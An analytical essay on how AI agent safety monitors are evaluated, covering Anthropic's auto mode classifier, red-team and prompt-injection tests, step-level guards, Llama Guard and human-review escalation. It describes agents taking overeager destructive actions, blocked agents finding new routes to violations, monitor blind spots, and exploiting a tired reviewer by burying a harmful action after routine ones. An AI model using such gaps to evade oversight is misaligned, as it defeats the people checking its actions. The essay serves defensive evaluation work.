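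Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems for safety, looked for weaknesses in the classifier during a two-week pilot. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the project. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

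On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had worked on directly, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the changes on those attacks would bring it to about 8%.

A stricter threshold could also lower the miss rate, and neither company gives false-positive rates from before and after the changes. But a stricter threshold alone would not make the classifier miss attacks it had caught before. Unless those new misses are random variation between runs, the added information changed how the classifier ranks actions. The false-positive rate would still have been worth reporting, because Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) names blocking too early as a risk for such monitors.

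Anthropic warns that the 7% applies only to these attacks, not to real traffic, and that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

In a separate test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent, repeating each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. The results are good for users, but they provide almost no evidence about the classifier because the models resisted almost every attack without it.

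### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable figures in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April 2026, they tested auto mode on 128 maintenance requests that had a clear purpose but often an unclear target. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to change, and an action counted as harmful if it affected anything else. In simulated environments, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones.

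Both rates are far worse than Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%, so a different threshold can't explain the gap.

Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never receives. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. The 51 harmful edits count as misses no matter how good the classifier is. On the 160 actions it did receive, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Even if it had missed only 17% of those harmful actions, auto mode's overall miss rate would have been about 47%.

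The choice of cases explains much of the rest. Ji and colleagues deliberately made the permitted and forbidden targets very similar, so the right verdict may depend on who owns a particular computing job. The owner might appear in the tool output, which the classifier doesn't receive. The harmless actions were also much closer to the boundary between permitted and forbidden than most of the 10,000 ordinary actions in Anthropic's test.

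On the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so blocking at random would have done about as well. But the pooled rates hide large differences between tasks. For all 253 actions, the counts are:

| Task | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling computing jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
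| Deleting code branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All tasks | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

For computing jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of the harmful actions and 11% of the harmless ones, which is far better than chance. Most of the harmful actions came from deleting stored files, where auto mode rarely blocked anything. More than a third of the harmless actions came from restarting services, and auto mode blocked about a third of those. Pooling these tasks makes the check seem unable to separate harmful actions from harmless ones at all.

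Auto mode's operating point also changed with the stakes. When requests concerned low-impact systems, it caught 11.9% of harmful actions and blocked 9.2% of harmless ones. For high-impact systems, the figures were 25.3% and 34.8%. It became stricter without getting better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones, which is roughly the effect of lowering a detector's threshold.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%, since they designed the test to be difficult. They ran each request only once and used a language model to judge the actions. A human checker agreed with the model's judgment in 44 of 50 sampled cases. The classifier has also changed since April.

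The test is still relevant to ordinary users. Anthropic's March post lists deleting too many branches and cancelling the wrong job among the mistakes auto mode is designed to block. The examples are adapted from Anthropic's incident log. A team whose agents often do this kind of maintenance should therefore expect more misses and more false blocks than the March figures suggest.

### Whether the evidence supported the default

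Anthropic was choosing between existing systems, and a comparison at the settings people use can be enough to make that choice without a full trade-off curve. The tester study is good evidence that auto mode catches more than people who approve prompts out of habit. About a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed. For those users, auto mode catches more than no check at all, and the drawback is an occasional retry.

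The evidence doesn't support replacing a careful reviewer with auto mode. Anthropic doesn't claim that it does, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Commenting on the August announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation.

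Harmless commands matched to the dangerous ones would have strengthened the case for the default. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each dangerous task in one of its tests with a closely matched harmless one to count false blocks. Anthropic may already have some of the human data it needs for this comparison, because its testers also answered ordinary prompts before and after the dangerous one.

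A curve would help with a different decision, how strict to make auto mode. Anthropic's two points are far apart, with false-positive rates of 0.4% and 8.5%. An operator could get a false-positive rate of about 2% and a miss rate of about 15% by skipping the second stage for a random fifth of flagged actions. A threshold chosen from a full curve might have a considerably lower miss rate at the same false-positive rate. Companies could then use a stricter setting for agents with access to production systems than for agents that only work on a test copy.

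A curve for the first stage would also show whether the second stage needs to reason. Anthropic could use the probability the model assigns to its one-token verdict as a score, and raise the threshold until the first stage blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. If the first stage then missed fewer than 17% of overeager actions, the quick check would be better on its own. That could happen, since Chegini and colleagues found that guards often catch less at strict thresholds when they reason. But with 52 real cases, Anthropic could detect only a large difference.

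The published operating points are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic now uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier. The August announcement gives new detection figures but no new false-positive rate.

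## Agent guards that block actions or ask a person

Developers of agent guards usually compare them on a plot with one dot per guard. The horizontal axis is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that still do harm with the guard running. The vertical axis is utility, usually the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents its guard this way. The guard is a small language model that checks each tool call before it runs. On AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, it cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while average utility fell by 2.8 points.

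Each dot is an operating point where attack success replaces the miss rate and lost utility replaces the false-positive rate. A reader can rank two guards from their dots only if one guard is better on both axes.

### One monitor at two settings

In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that decides before each action whether the agent may continue, should ask for clarification or must stop. They tested it on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. An attack counts as successful if the monitor doesn't intervene by the last step at which it could still prevent the harm. They measured utility as the share of safe runs that the monitor never flags, not the share of tasks completed.

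| Guard | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters, default | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters, favouring utility | 32.4% | 84.3% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

The first two rows come from the same method and training data, with one reward changed. If two companies had published them, they would look like competing products with different strengths.

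Gu and colleagues trained StepSafe with reinforcement learning on recorded runs. Before any risk is visible, the monitor receives a reward of 1 for letting the agent continue and −1 for interrupting it. At the last step where the monitor can prevent harm, it receives 1 for stopping the agent and −1 for any other decision. To favour utility, Gu and colleagues raised the reward for correctly continuing from 1 to 1.25 and retrained the model.

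Suppose the monitor thinks that a step needs a stop with probability *p*, and let *r* be the reward for correctly continuing. Stopping earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average and continuing earns *r*(1 − *p*) − *p*, so stopping pays when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{3+r}.$$

The change in reward raises this threshold from 50% to about 53%. These are probabilities in a balanced mix, because training gives safe and dangerous steps equal total weight. Utility rose by 4.3 points and attack success by 4.8 points along with this small shift.

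The retrained model has almost the same attack success rate as StepGuard and 5.8 points more utility. The default model already beats StepGuard on both measures, so this matched comparison adds only the size of StepSafe's lead at that attack success rate. StepGuard has only one plotted point, so neither comparison shows how it would perform at a stricter or looser setting. At ShieldAgent's attack success rate of 4.7%, for example, either StepSafe or StepGuard could be ahead.

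The match also depends on which runs are counted. The attack success rate covers only runs with a verified harm step, but Gu and colleagues also publish the detection rate minus the false-positive rate for all runs. Together with utility, this implies that the default model catches 73.0% of unsafe runs, StepGuard 67.7% and the utility-favouring model 64.0%. Across all runs, the utility-favouring model misses more unsafe runs than StepGuard but raises fewer false alarms, so neither is clearly better. The default model still beats StepGuard on both measures, which makes it the stronger evidence. Over three training runs, its attack success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points and its utility 0.8. Its five-point lead in attack success is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky training run, but its 1.5-point lead in utility is slim.

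A second dot also helps in judging the larger StepSafe model, which has 5.9 points less attack success than the default and 5.2 points less utility. A straight line through the smaller model's two dots, extended to the larger model's utility, gives an attack success rate of 21.8%, compared with 21.7% for the larger model. Most of the larger model's apparent gain in safety could therefore come from a stricter setting. Trade-off curves usually flatten as settings get stricter, so the larger model probably has some real advantage, but measuring it would require testing a stricter version of the smaller model.

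Training can also improve a guard's operating point with little trade-off. Zheng and colleagues trained their guard with more weight on whichever class, safe or unsafe, it was getting wrong more often. Compared with ordinary training, this raised utility by up to 6.7 points and attack success by only 0.3.

Training a separate model for each operating point takes a lot of compute. StepSafe already outputs a risk score from 0 to 100 with each decision, so a developer could try thresholding that score, or the probability of the decision's tokens, to get a full curve from one model.

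### A yes-or-no guard against a curve

Some guards give no score at all. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, compared Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta that answers "safe" or "unsafe", with language models that rate each action from 0 to 100. Llama Guard has one dot on each test set:

| Test set | Violations flagged | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's own set of 60 tool calls | 85% | 9% |
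| AgentDojo | 54% | 10% |

A different threshold can't explain the drop, since detection fell by 31 points while false blocks hardly changed. Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard learned categories of harmful content, which only partly cover the ways an agent can break a policy. The size of the drop is uncertain because the AgentDojo test used only 35 attack instructions, given as bare text along with 97 ordinary requests. Llama Guard detected 19 of the 35 attacks (54%), with a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 70%.

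Llama Guard has a single operating point, at which it flags 54% of violations with a false-positive rate of 10%. An evaluator can still compare it with a judge that has a full trade-off curve by setting the judge to the same false-positive rate. If the judge then flags more than 54% of violations, it is the better choice for anyone who accepts that rate. The comparison doesn't extend to a false-positive limit of 1%, because Llama Guard has no threshold to raise. Its operator could reach 1% only by ignoring nine in ten flags at random, which would also reduce detection to about 5%.

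Ray reports that scored judges with an equal or higher AUROC beat Llama Guard's single operating point on AgentDojo. Establishing that result requires the full curves, because AUROC alone is not enough. The AUROCs of Ray's 23 judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and by the inequality used for the sleeper-agent probe, even 0.86 is compatible with a detection rate of zero at a 10% false-positive rate. Three judges with AUROCs of about 0.81 had visibly different curves at low false-positive rates.

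By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, scored and yes-or-no guards also share a limit. For any given miss rate, a guard blocks the fewest permitted actions if it ranks cases by how many times more common they are among violations than among permitted actions, then flags from the top until the miss rate is met. No guard using the same information can do better, whatever form its answer takes.

Giving a guard more information can change this limit. In another experiment, Ray made 123 pairs whose members had the same action and text. The instruction came from the user in one member and from a tool's output, which had no authority, in the other. A guard that reads only the action can't beat chance on these pairs. When also given the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised member as riskier 97% of the time. A judge with 3 billion parameters had the same information but did so only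 56% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance (ties counted half).

### Blocked agents try something else

The plotted points for StepSafe and Llama Guard come from recorded material, in which a block can't change what happens next. A live agent may react to a block by trying another route. Ray proves that two systems with the same ROC curve and the same unguarded behaviour can therefore behave differently once a guard blocks actions. After a block, one agent ends its task safely, while the other proposes a new violation that the guard also has to catch. An evaluator with only recordings of unguarded runs couldn't tell the two systems apart.

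Ray therefore also ran a live agent on AgentDojo under attack, for 949 episodes with each guard:

| Guard | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge looks far safer because it blocks most of what the agent does. The two judges also use different thresholds, so the table doesn't show which is better. The larger judge's reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

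The choice of tasks also shifts all three dots. No attack succeeded in the 560 episodes of office work, with or without a guard, and leaving these episodes out raises the unguarded attack success rate from 4.7% to 11.6%. The smaller judge had no successful attacks to prevent in the office episodes, but it still cut the share of completed tasks there from 26.4% to 16.3%.

In a rerun of the other 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge and five succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as proof that blocking can push an agent into a different attack. Some of them may be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks without a judge on these episodes changed from 45 to 38 between the two runs. Comparing two unguarded runs episode by episode would show how many such changes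 to expect by chance.

### Asking a person

Many guards pass doubtful actions to a person, and a published operating point is often calculated as if that person were always right. Gu and colleagues count a question to the user as an intervention if the stated risk is at least 50. Their 27.6% figure therefore holds only if the user never approves a harmful action after being asked.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines a guard that either allows a coding agent's action or escalates it to a reviewer. Turan chose 125 difficult actions as the test set and labelled them by hand: 42 are safe, 52 need approval and 31 are actions the agent should never take. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and Claude Haiku gives the rest a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions that score below a threshold. Coverage is the share of actions it allows, and selective risk is the share of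 allowed actions that are dangerous.

The area under this curve, AURC, is about 0.374. With 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, a random order would give about 0.66 and a perfect one about 0.30, so the scores rank the actions fairly well. But to catch every dangerous action, the guard must escalate nearly 100% of the safe ones. A single dangerous action with a very low score can cause this, so the zero-miss point is a poor guide to the rest of the curve.

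Turan also looked for the threshold with the lowest total penalty, counting 1 for escalating a safe action and 50 for allowing one that the agent should never take. That threshold escalates almost everything. The penalties nearly guarantee this result, because allowing a single forbidden action adds more than escalating all 42 safe ones. Any threshold that allows a forbidden action is therefore worse than escalating everything. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change the best threshold.

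The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had language models label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority verdict matched Turan's label for 74% of the actions, so a guard that copied the majority would be scored as wrong on the other 26%. Real reviewers might agree more or less, since Turan instructed the simulated ones to differ in caution.

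### A reviewer who tires

Selective risk leaves out the escalated actions. A guard that escalates everything therefore makes no errors of its own, however much harm the reviewer approves. To count all the harm, let *m* be the share of dangerous actions that the guard allows and *h* the share of escalated dangerous actions that the reviewer approves. The share that gets through is

$$m + (1-m)\,h.$$

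If *h* is constant, escalating more dangerous actions can only help. Turan assumes instead that the reviewer tires. At the ℓ-th review, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\bigr),$$

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards.

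Suppose dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue. A reviewer with this capacity who receives all 125 actions would approve about 52% of the dangerous ones, while a reviewer who receives 80 would approve about 36% of them. Sending only 80 is therefore safer as long as the guard wrongly allows fewer than about a quarter of the dangerous actions. Turan's simulation with the real scores finds the same pattern:

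| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These rates apply only to a queue of 125 actions. If the queue had 20 actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 could check them all without tiring, so escalating every action would be safest.

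An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by placing a harmful action after many routine ones. In the simulation, if the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the harmful one gets through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. If the guard escalates only 26%, the reviewer has seen about 13 of the 50 and still catches the harmful action. This protection ends at around 100 routine actions, when even the lower rate sends the reviewer more than they can handle.

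Turan says that the best rate falls below full escalation because the model assumes fatigue. Anthropic's study of permission prompts supports the direction of this effect, since its paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But they blocked only about 17% even at the start, so a model that assumes a fresh reviewer never errs greatly overestimates how many dangerous actions people block. An operator can measure *h* by inserting harmless test actions that look dangerous at different points in the queue. The operator can then estimate, for each threshold, how much harm passes both the guard and the person at the workload that threshold creates.

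### Alarms that come too late or too early

A ROC curve drawn from whole runs counts early and late alarms the same way, as do the per-task detection rates in the customer-service test. In Gu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard, a general content-safety model, flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs but only 24.4% in time to prevent the harm.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures when guards raise their first alarm, using coding-agent runs in which annotators marked the first harmful step. Its early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at that step or up to three steps later. A guard made of 847 text patterns detected 86% of harmful runs, but its early intervention rate was 0.23, about the same as for alarms at random times (0.24). More than three quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong.

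Because the early intervention rate covers only detected runs, a guard that catches almost no harmful runs can still score well. Multiplying this rate by the detection rate corrects for this by giving the share of all harmful runs flagged within the window. That share is about 20% for the pattern-based guard (0.86 × 0.23). Felicia and colleagues report an early intervention rate of 0.89 for a detector that judges the meaning of actions. A detector with that rate would match the pattern-based guard's share if it caught only 22% of harmful runs.

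Felicia and colleagues give no credit for an alarm before the first harmful step, whereas Gu and colleagues' attack success rate gives it full credit. Which scoring is right depends on what happens after the alarm. If the guard stops the run, an early alarm prevents the harm, even if only by luck, but the same tendency to raise alarms early reduces utility on safe runs. If the alarm goes to a person, that person finds nothing wrong and may let the agent continue. For the smaller StepSafe model, the first intervention came two or more steps before the harmful step in 19.5% of unsafe runs, one step before it in 29.4% and at that step in 29.7%. In the remaining 21.3%, it came too late or never.

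An evaluator can include timing in the curve by counting only timely alarms as hits at each threshold. If alarms before the first harmful step earn no credit, lowering the threshold can reduce the hit rate. A lower threshold makes the first alarm in a run come earlier, so some late alarms now come early enough to prevent harm, but some previously timely alarms now come before the first harmful step.

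## When one operating point is enough

One operating point can be enough to answer a narrow question. An operator who already knows how serious each kind of mistake is, or who can't change the threshold, may not need the rest of the curve.

### Known costs

Suppose an operator knows the base rate π and can put a price on each mistake, c_M for a miss and c_F for a false alarm. A detector with detection rate T and false-positive rate F then has an expected cost per case of

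$$C = \pi(1-T)\,c_M + (1-\pi)F\,c_F.$$

The formula uses only the two rates at the chosen threshold, so one published point from each detector is enough to choose between the two published settings. Detector B at a 10% false-positive rate has 35 fewer misses and 891 more false alarms than detector A at 1%. The two settings are equally good when a miss is 891/35, or about 25.5, times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a reviewer two minutes and a miss takes eight hours to repair, the ratio is 240 and B's setting takes less total time. If the repair takes only 20 minutes, the ratio is 10 and A's setting takes less.

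The operator doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, since any ratio well above 25.5 leads to the same choice. But the base rate matters just as much. The break-even ratio falls to 2.3 if one action in ten is harmful and rises to 257 if one in a thousand is. An operator who is sure that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm still can't choose without knowing whether the base rate is 1% or 0.1%.

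On the ROC plot, points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope

$$\frac{dT}{dF} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_F}{\pi\,c_M}.$$

At the break-even ratio this slope is 99/25.5, or 3.9, which is also the slope of the line from A's point to B's. The point on a curve with the lowest expected cost is the last one that a line of this slope touches as it slides towards the top left corner. Rarer harm or less costly misses make the line steeper and move the best point to the left. If the score is an accurate probability of harm, the same costs give the threshold directly, without a plot, as in Chow's rule. At a ratio of 25.5, the operator should flag anything with more than a 3.8% chance of being harmful.

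Readers can't tell from the two published points whether a third setting would have a lower C than both. A developer who knows how bad each kind of error is for the users can calculate C at every threshold and publish the one with the lowest C. Google's weighted threshold works this way, and its weights already include the base rate.

### A limit fixed in advance

Some operators have a limit on false alarms instead of weights for each kind of error. A team that can read only 100 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions needs the detector with the highest detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson form of the problem, which is to maximise the detection rate T subject to the false-positive rate F ≤ α, where α is the limit. Once α is fixed, the operator can choose between systems by comparing their detection rates at α, so one point per system is enough.

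The same choice exists for models that decline to answer. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) contrasts minimising expected cost with fixing either risk or coverage and optimising the other, and cites a proof that the two approaches are equivalent. For a detector, a limit on the false-positive rate therefore implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If we interpolate linearly between the known points, a 1% false-positive rate is the best setting for A only if a miss is between 1.65 and 45 times as bad as a false alarm. For B the range is 3.3 to 14. An operator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad has therefore set the limit too low for either detector, unless reviewers can't read any more.

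A test may not be able to measure detection at exactly the false-alarm limit. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a scored screening classifier, which they call a gate, on 482 safe stand-ins for harmful cases and 362 harmless cases. Each false alarm adds 0.276 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, so no threshold gives exactly 1%. The gate's published "1%" point has four false alarms, a rate of 1.105%, and detects 72% of the stand-ins. Allowing only three false alarms would lower the rate to 0.829% and detection to 71%.

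The detection rate hardly changes here, but four cases are few to base a threshold on. If the harmless cases are independent, a threshold set at the fourth-highest of 362 scores has a 95% probability of an actual false-positive rate between about 0.3% and 2.4%. The problem is worse for a variant that Ali and colleagues trained to ignore a possible shortcut in the data. Its AUROC was 0.985 (95% interval 0.973 to 0.993), but its detection rate at the same strict setting was 54% (95% interval 2% to 91%). An operator with a 1% limit on false positives needs to know that detection rate, and this test is too small to estimate it precisely.

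### One system ahead throughout the range

One detector dominates another when its ROC curve is on or above the other's at every false-positive rate the operator might choose. For any setting of the lower detector in that range, the higher one has a setting with the same false-positive rate and no more misses. The higher detector is therefore at least as good however the operator weighs false positives against misses, and comparing the two at any single rate in the range will never rank the worse one higher.

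A dominates B below a 7% false-positive rate, so an operator who will never accept more than 5% can compare them at one point. One point is also enough to compare the two modes of the safety-trained guard in Chegini and colleagues' study, at least at the rates they published. The curves for the two modes of their hallucination detector cross, so one point is not enough to compare those.

Nobody can confirm from a single point that one system dominates another. The developer has to plot both curves first, but can then publish one point and state the range over which the curves don't cross. The size of the lead may still vary a lot. For example, A's lead over B falls from 30 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate to 10 at 5%.

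### Settings that users can't change

People who use a deployed guard often have no access to its threshold. They want to know how often it will stop them and how much it will miss, and both can be measured at the setting in use.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tests DonkeyRail, a public classifier that compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent has retrieved, because a close resemblance may mean that the reply is passing on a planted instruction. With one language model writing the replies, DonkeyRail's default threshold of 0.5 missed 8 of the 19 replies that carried a working instruction to later agents, and it flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Those figures are enough for anyone deciding whether to install DonkeyRail with its defaults. A developer who wants to know whether text similarity could work at some other threshold needs the full trade-off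 curve.

Other systems have a threshold that makes no difference to detection. *NEXUS*, by Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. Fixed rules look for violations such as missing permissions or exposed passwords, and a small statistical model gives the plan a risk score from 0 to 1. The monitor then works through these cases in order:

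| Violations found | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical | Block |
| One critical | Block if the risk score is at least 0.75, otherwise ask the user |
| At least one of high severity | Ask the user |
| At least one of medium severity | Ask the agent to revise the plan |
| None of these | Ask the user if the risk score is at least 0.70, otherwise allow |

The 0.75 threshold affects only the kind of intervention. The 0.70 threshold could affect whether the monitor intervenes at all, but it made almost no difference in the test. The monitor intervened on 97 of 103 unsafe plans and one of 25 safe ones, and the share of unsafe plans caught stayed at 94.2% for every pair of thresholds tried. NEXUS therefore has one operating point for detection on this test. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the rules firing on every unsafe plan, which can't be quite right, since the monitor missed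 six. They also note that the thresholds could matter on a test with more medium-risk plans.

The thresholds did affect how often NEXUS chose the right one of its four responses, which ranged from 59% to 67% across the listed settings. An operator who cares how often the agent interrupts the user therefore still needs more than one operating point.

The cost analysis in the paper is less convincing. Hossain and colleagues looked for the pair of thresholds with the lowest cost under 25 combinations of costs for allowing unsafe plans and stopping safe ones, and found the same pair every time. Neither error rate changed with the thresholds, so those costs couldn't affect the choice. That left only the cost of interventions, which their formula sets at 1 for a block and 0.3 for asking the user, whether or not the response was right. The lowest-cost thresholds should therefore be the ones that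 block least, but Hossain and colleagues report the pair with the most correct responses.

### Comparing a yes-or-no model with a scored one

Ali and colleagues compared the gate with five language models that give only a verdict, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases from their test set. For each model, they set the gate's threshold to give no more false alarms than the model did. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-next-80b flagged only 1% and 2% of the harmful cases. The other three left many cases without a verdict:

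| Model | Harmful cases with a verdict | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases the gate flags with as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 | 11 | 0 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 69 | 54 | 12 | 100 |

The published table gives Opus a detection rate of 38%, or 11 of the 29 harmful cases it judged, while the gate's rate covers all 100 harmful cases. Counting unanswered cases as allowed lowers Opus's rate to 11% and DeepSeek's from 78% to 54%.

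The two Claude models mostly refused to judge the cases they left out, and a guard's refusal may still stop a case. If refusals count as flags, Opus flags 82 harmful cases and 18 harmless ones, and Sonnet flags 59 and 37. The gate flags all 100 harmful cases and 12 harmless ones, so it does better however refusals are counted.

The size of the gate's lead is much less certain. Its 63% has a 95% interval of 45% to 98%, and zero false alarms in 100 harmless cases is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The comparison is firmer on the full test set. Counting refusals as flags, Opus catches 83% there at an 8% false-positive rate, and the gate catches 99% at the same rate. The gate's threshold at that rate depends on about 29 harmless cases instead of four. For the same comparison with Sonnet, it depends on about 136, but at Sonnet's 38% false-positive rate almost any decent score would catch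 nearly everything, so we learn little about the gate.

### The costs hidden in an area

Reporting AUROC doesn't require explicitly choosing costs or a threshold, but *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that AUROC has costs built into it, and that they differ from one classifier to another.

The two example detectors show how this happens. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, with each rate counting equally. Each stretch of a ROC curve has a slope, and by the equal-cost formula that slope corresponds to one ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. With straight lines between the known points and a base rate of 1%, the ratios are:

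| False-positive rates | Weight in AUROC | Cost ratio for A | Cost ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 1% | 1.65 | 3.3 |
| 1–10% | 9% | 45 | 14 |
| 10–100% | 90% | 446 | 1,782 |

Nine tenths of the weight in A's average falls where a miss costs 446 false alarms. For B, the same weight falls where a miss costs 1,782. Yet the cost of a miss depends on the operator's situation and should be the same for both detectors. (Hand's derivation averages expected cost instead of the detection rate, and weights each threshold by how many cases of either kind score there. When harm is this rare, the weights are almost the same.)

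Hand proposed a replacement, the H measure, which averages expected cost over the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. Someone has to choose that distribution, and Hand (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, suggested a new standard choice, partly for data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that AUROC has a consistent meaning after all. Hand had assumed that the operator always uses the best threshold for the costs. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, and that all cost weightings are equally likely. Expected cost is then a linear function of AUROC, and the weights no longer depend on the classifier. If each kind of mistake costs 1 on average,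 the expected cost per case is

$$\frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{2} + 2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make AUROC much more useful to an operator. At a base rate of 1%, the formula gives 0.493 for A and 0.491 for B. Both are close to 0.5 because a threshold set at a random case's score flags about half of all cases on average. An operator with a 1% limit on false positives would never run a detector that flags so many cases.

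Two other summaries keep more of the curve than a single point and stay closer to the operator's choice. A partial area is the area under the curve across only the false-positive rates an operator might accept, usually given as a share of the largest area possible in that range. For rates below 1%, A has 30% of the possible area and B has 15%. For rates below 10%, A has 66% and B has 58%. A has the larger partial area for any upper limit below about 16%, although B is the better detector at every rate above 7%. The upper limit therefore needs as much justification as a threshold would.

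A cost curve shows expected cost directly. Its horizontal axis combines the base rate and the prices into one number,

$$x = \frac{\pi c_M}{\pi c_M + (1-\pi)c_F},$$

and its vertical axis shows the expected cost as a share of what a detector that got every case wrong would cost:

$$x(1-T) + (1-x)F.$$

Each operating point becomes a straight line. A's 1% setting runs from 0.01 on the left to 0.40 on the right, and B's 10% setting runs from 0.10 to 0.05. They cross at x = 0.20, which corresponds to the break-even ratio of 25.5 at a base rate of 1%. An operator who knows only that x is between 0.3 and 0.6 can see that B's setting is better, because its line is lower over that whole range. A detector's full cost curve follows the lowest of its lines at each x. Flach and colleagues recommend the area under this curve for anyone who wants one number and will use the best threshold. This area weights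 x the same way for every detector.

### What to publish with a single point

Rates without counts can hide serious mistakes. Xiao recalculated the published operating points of 21 versions of the DonkeyRail classifier. One version had a published false-positive rate of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5, but a direct count gave 23 false positives in 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%.

That version is a rule with a single cut-off, so it gives every case one of two scores, say 0.98 and 0. A threshold of 0.98 flags 1.5% of harmless cases, and a threshold of 0 flags all of them. The published code drew a straight line between those two points, which gave a rate of about 50% at a threshold of 0.5. But no case scores between 0 and 0.98, so every threshold in that gap flags the same 23 cases. All 21 versions had at least one wrong rate, though most of the errors must have been harder to notice. For the main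 version, the false-positive rate changed from 2.2% to 1.9%. The AUROC was unaffected because the scores were right.

Counts can also expose a wrong summary figure. The 97 hits, six misses and one false alarm for NEXUS give an F1 score of 0.965, but the paper reports 0.949.

A report should also explain how the developer chose the threshold and on which data, because the false-positive rate can be much higher on other data. Xiao set a second DonkeyRail threshold high enough to flag at most three of 192 legitimate replies in the calibration data, and it flagged none. On replies to new kinds of request, the same method produced 15 false alarms in 192 with one language model and 69 in 192 with another. It also reduced detection for the first model from 11 of 19 to one of 19.

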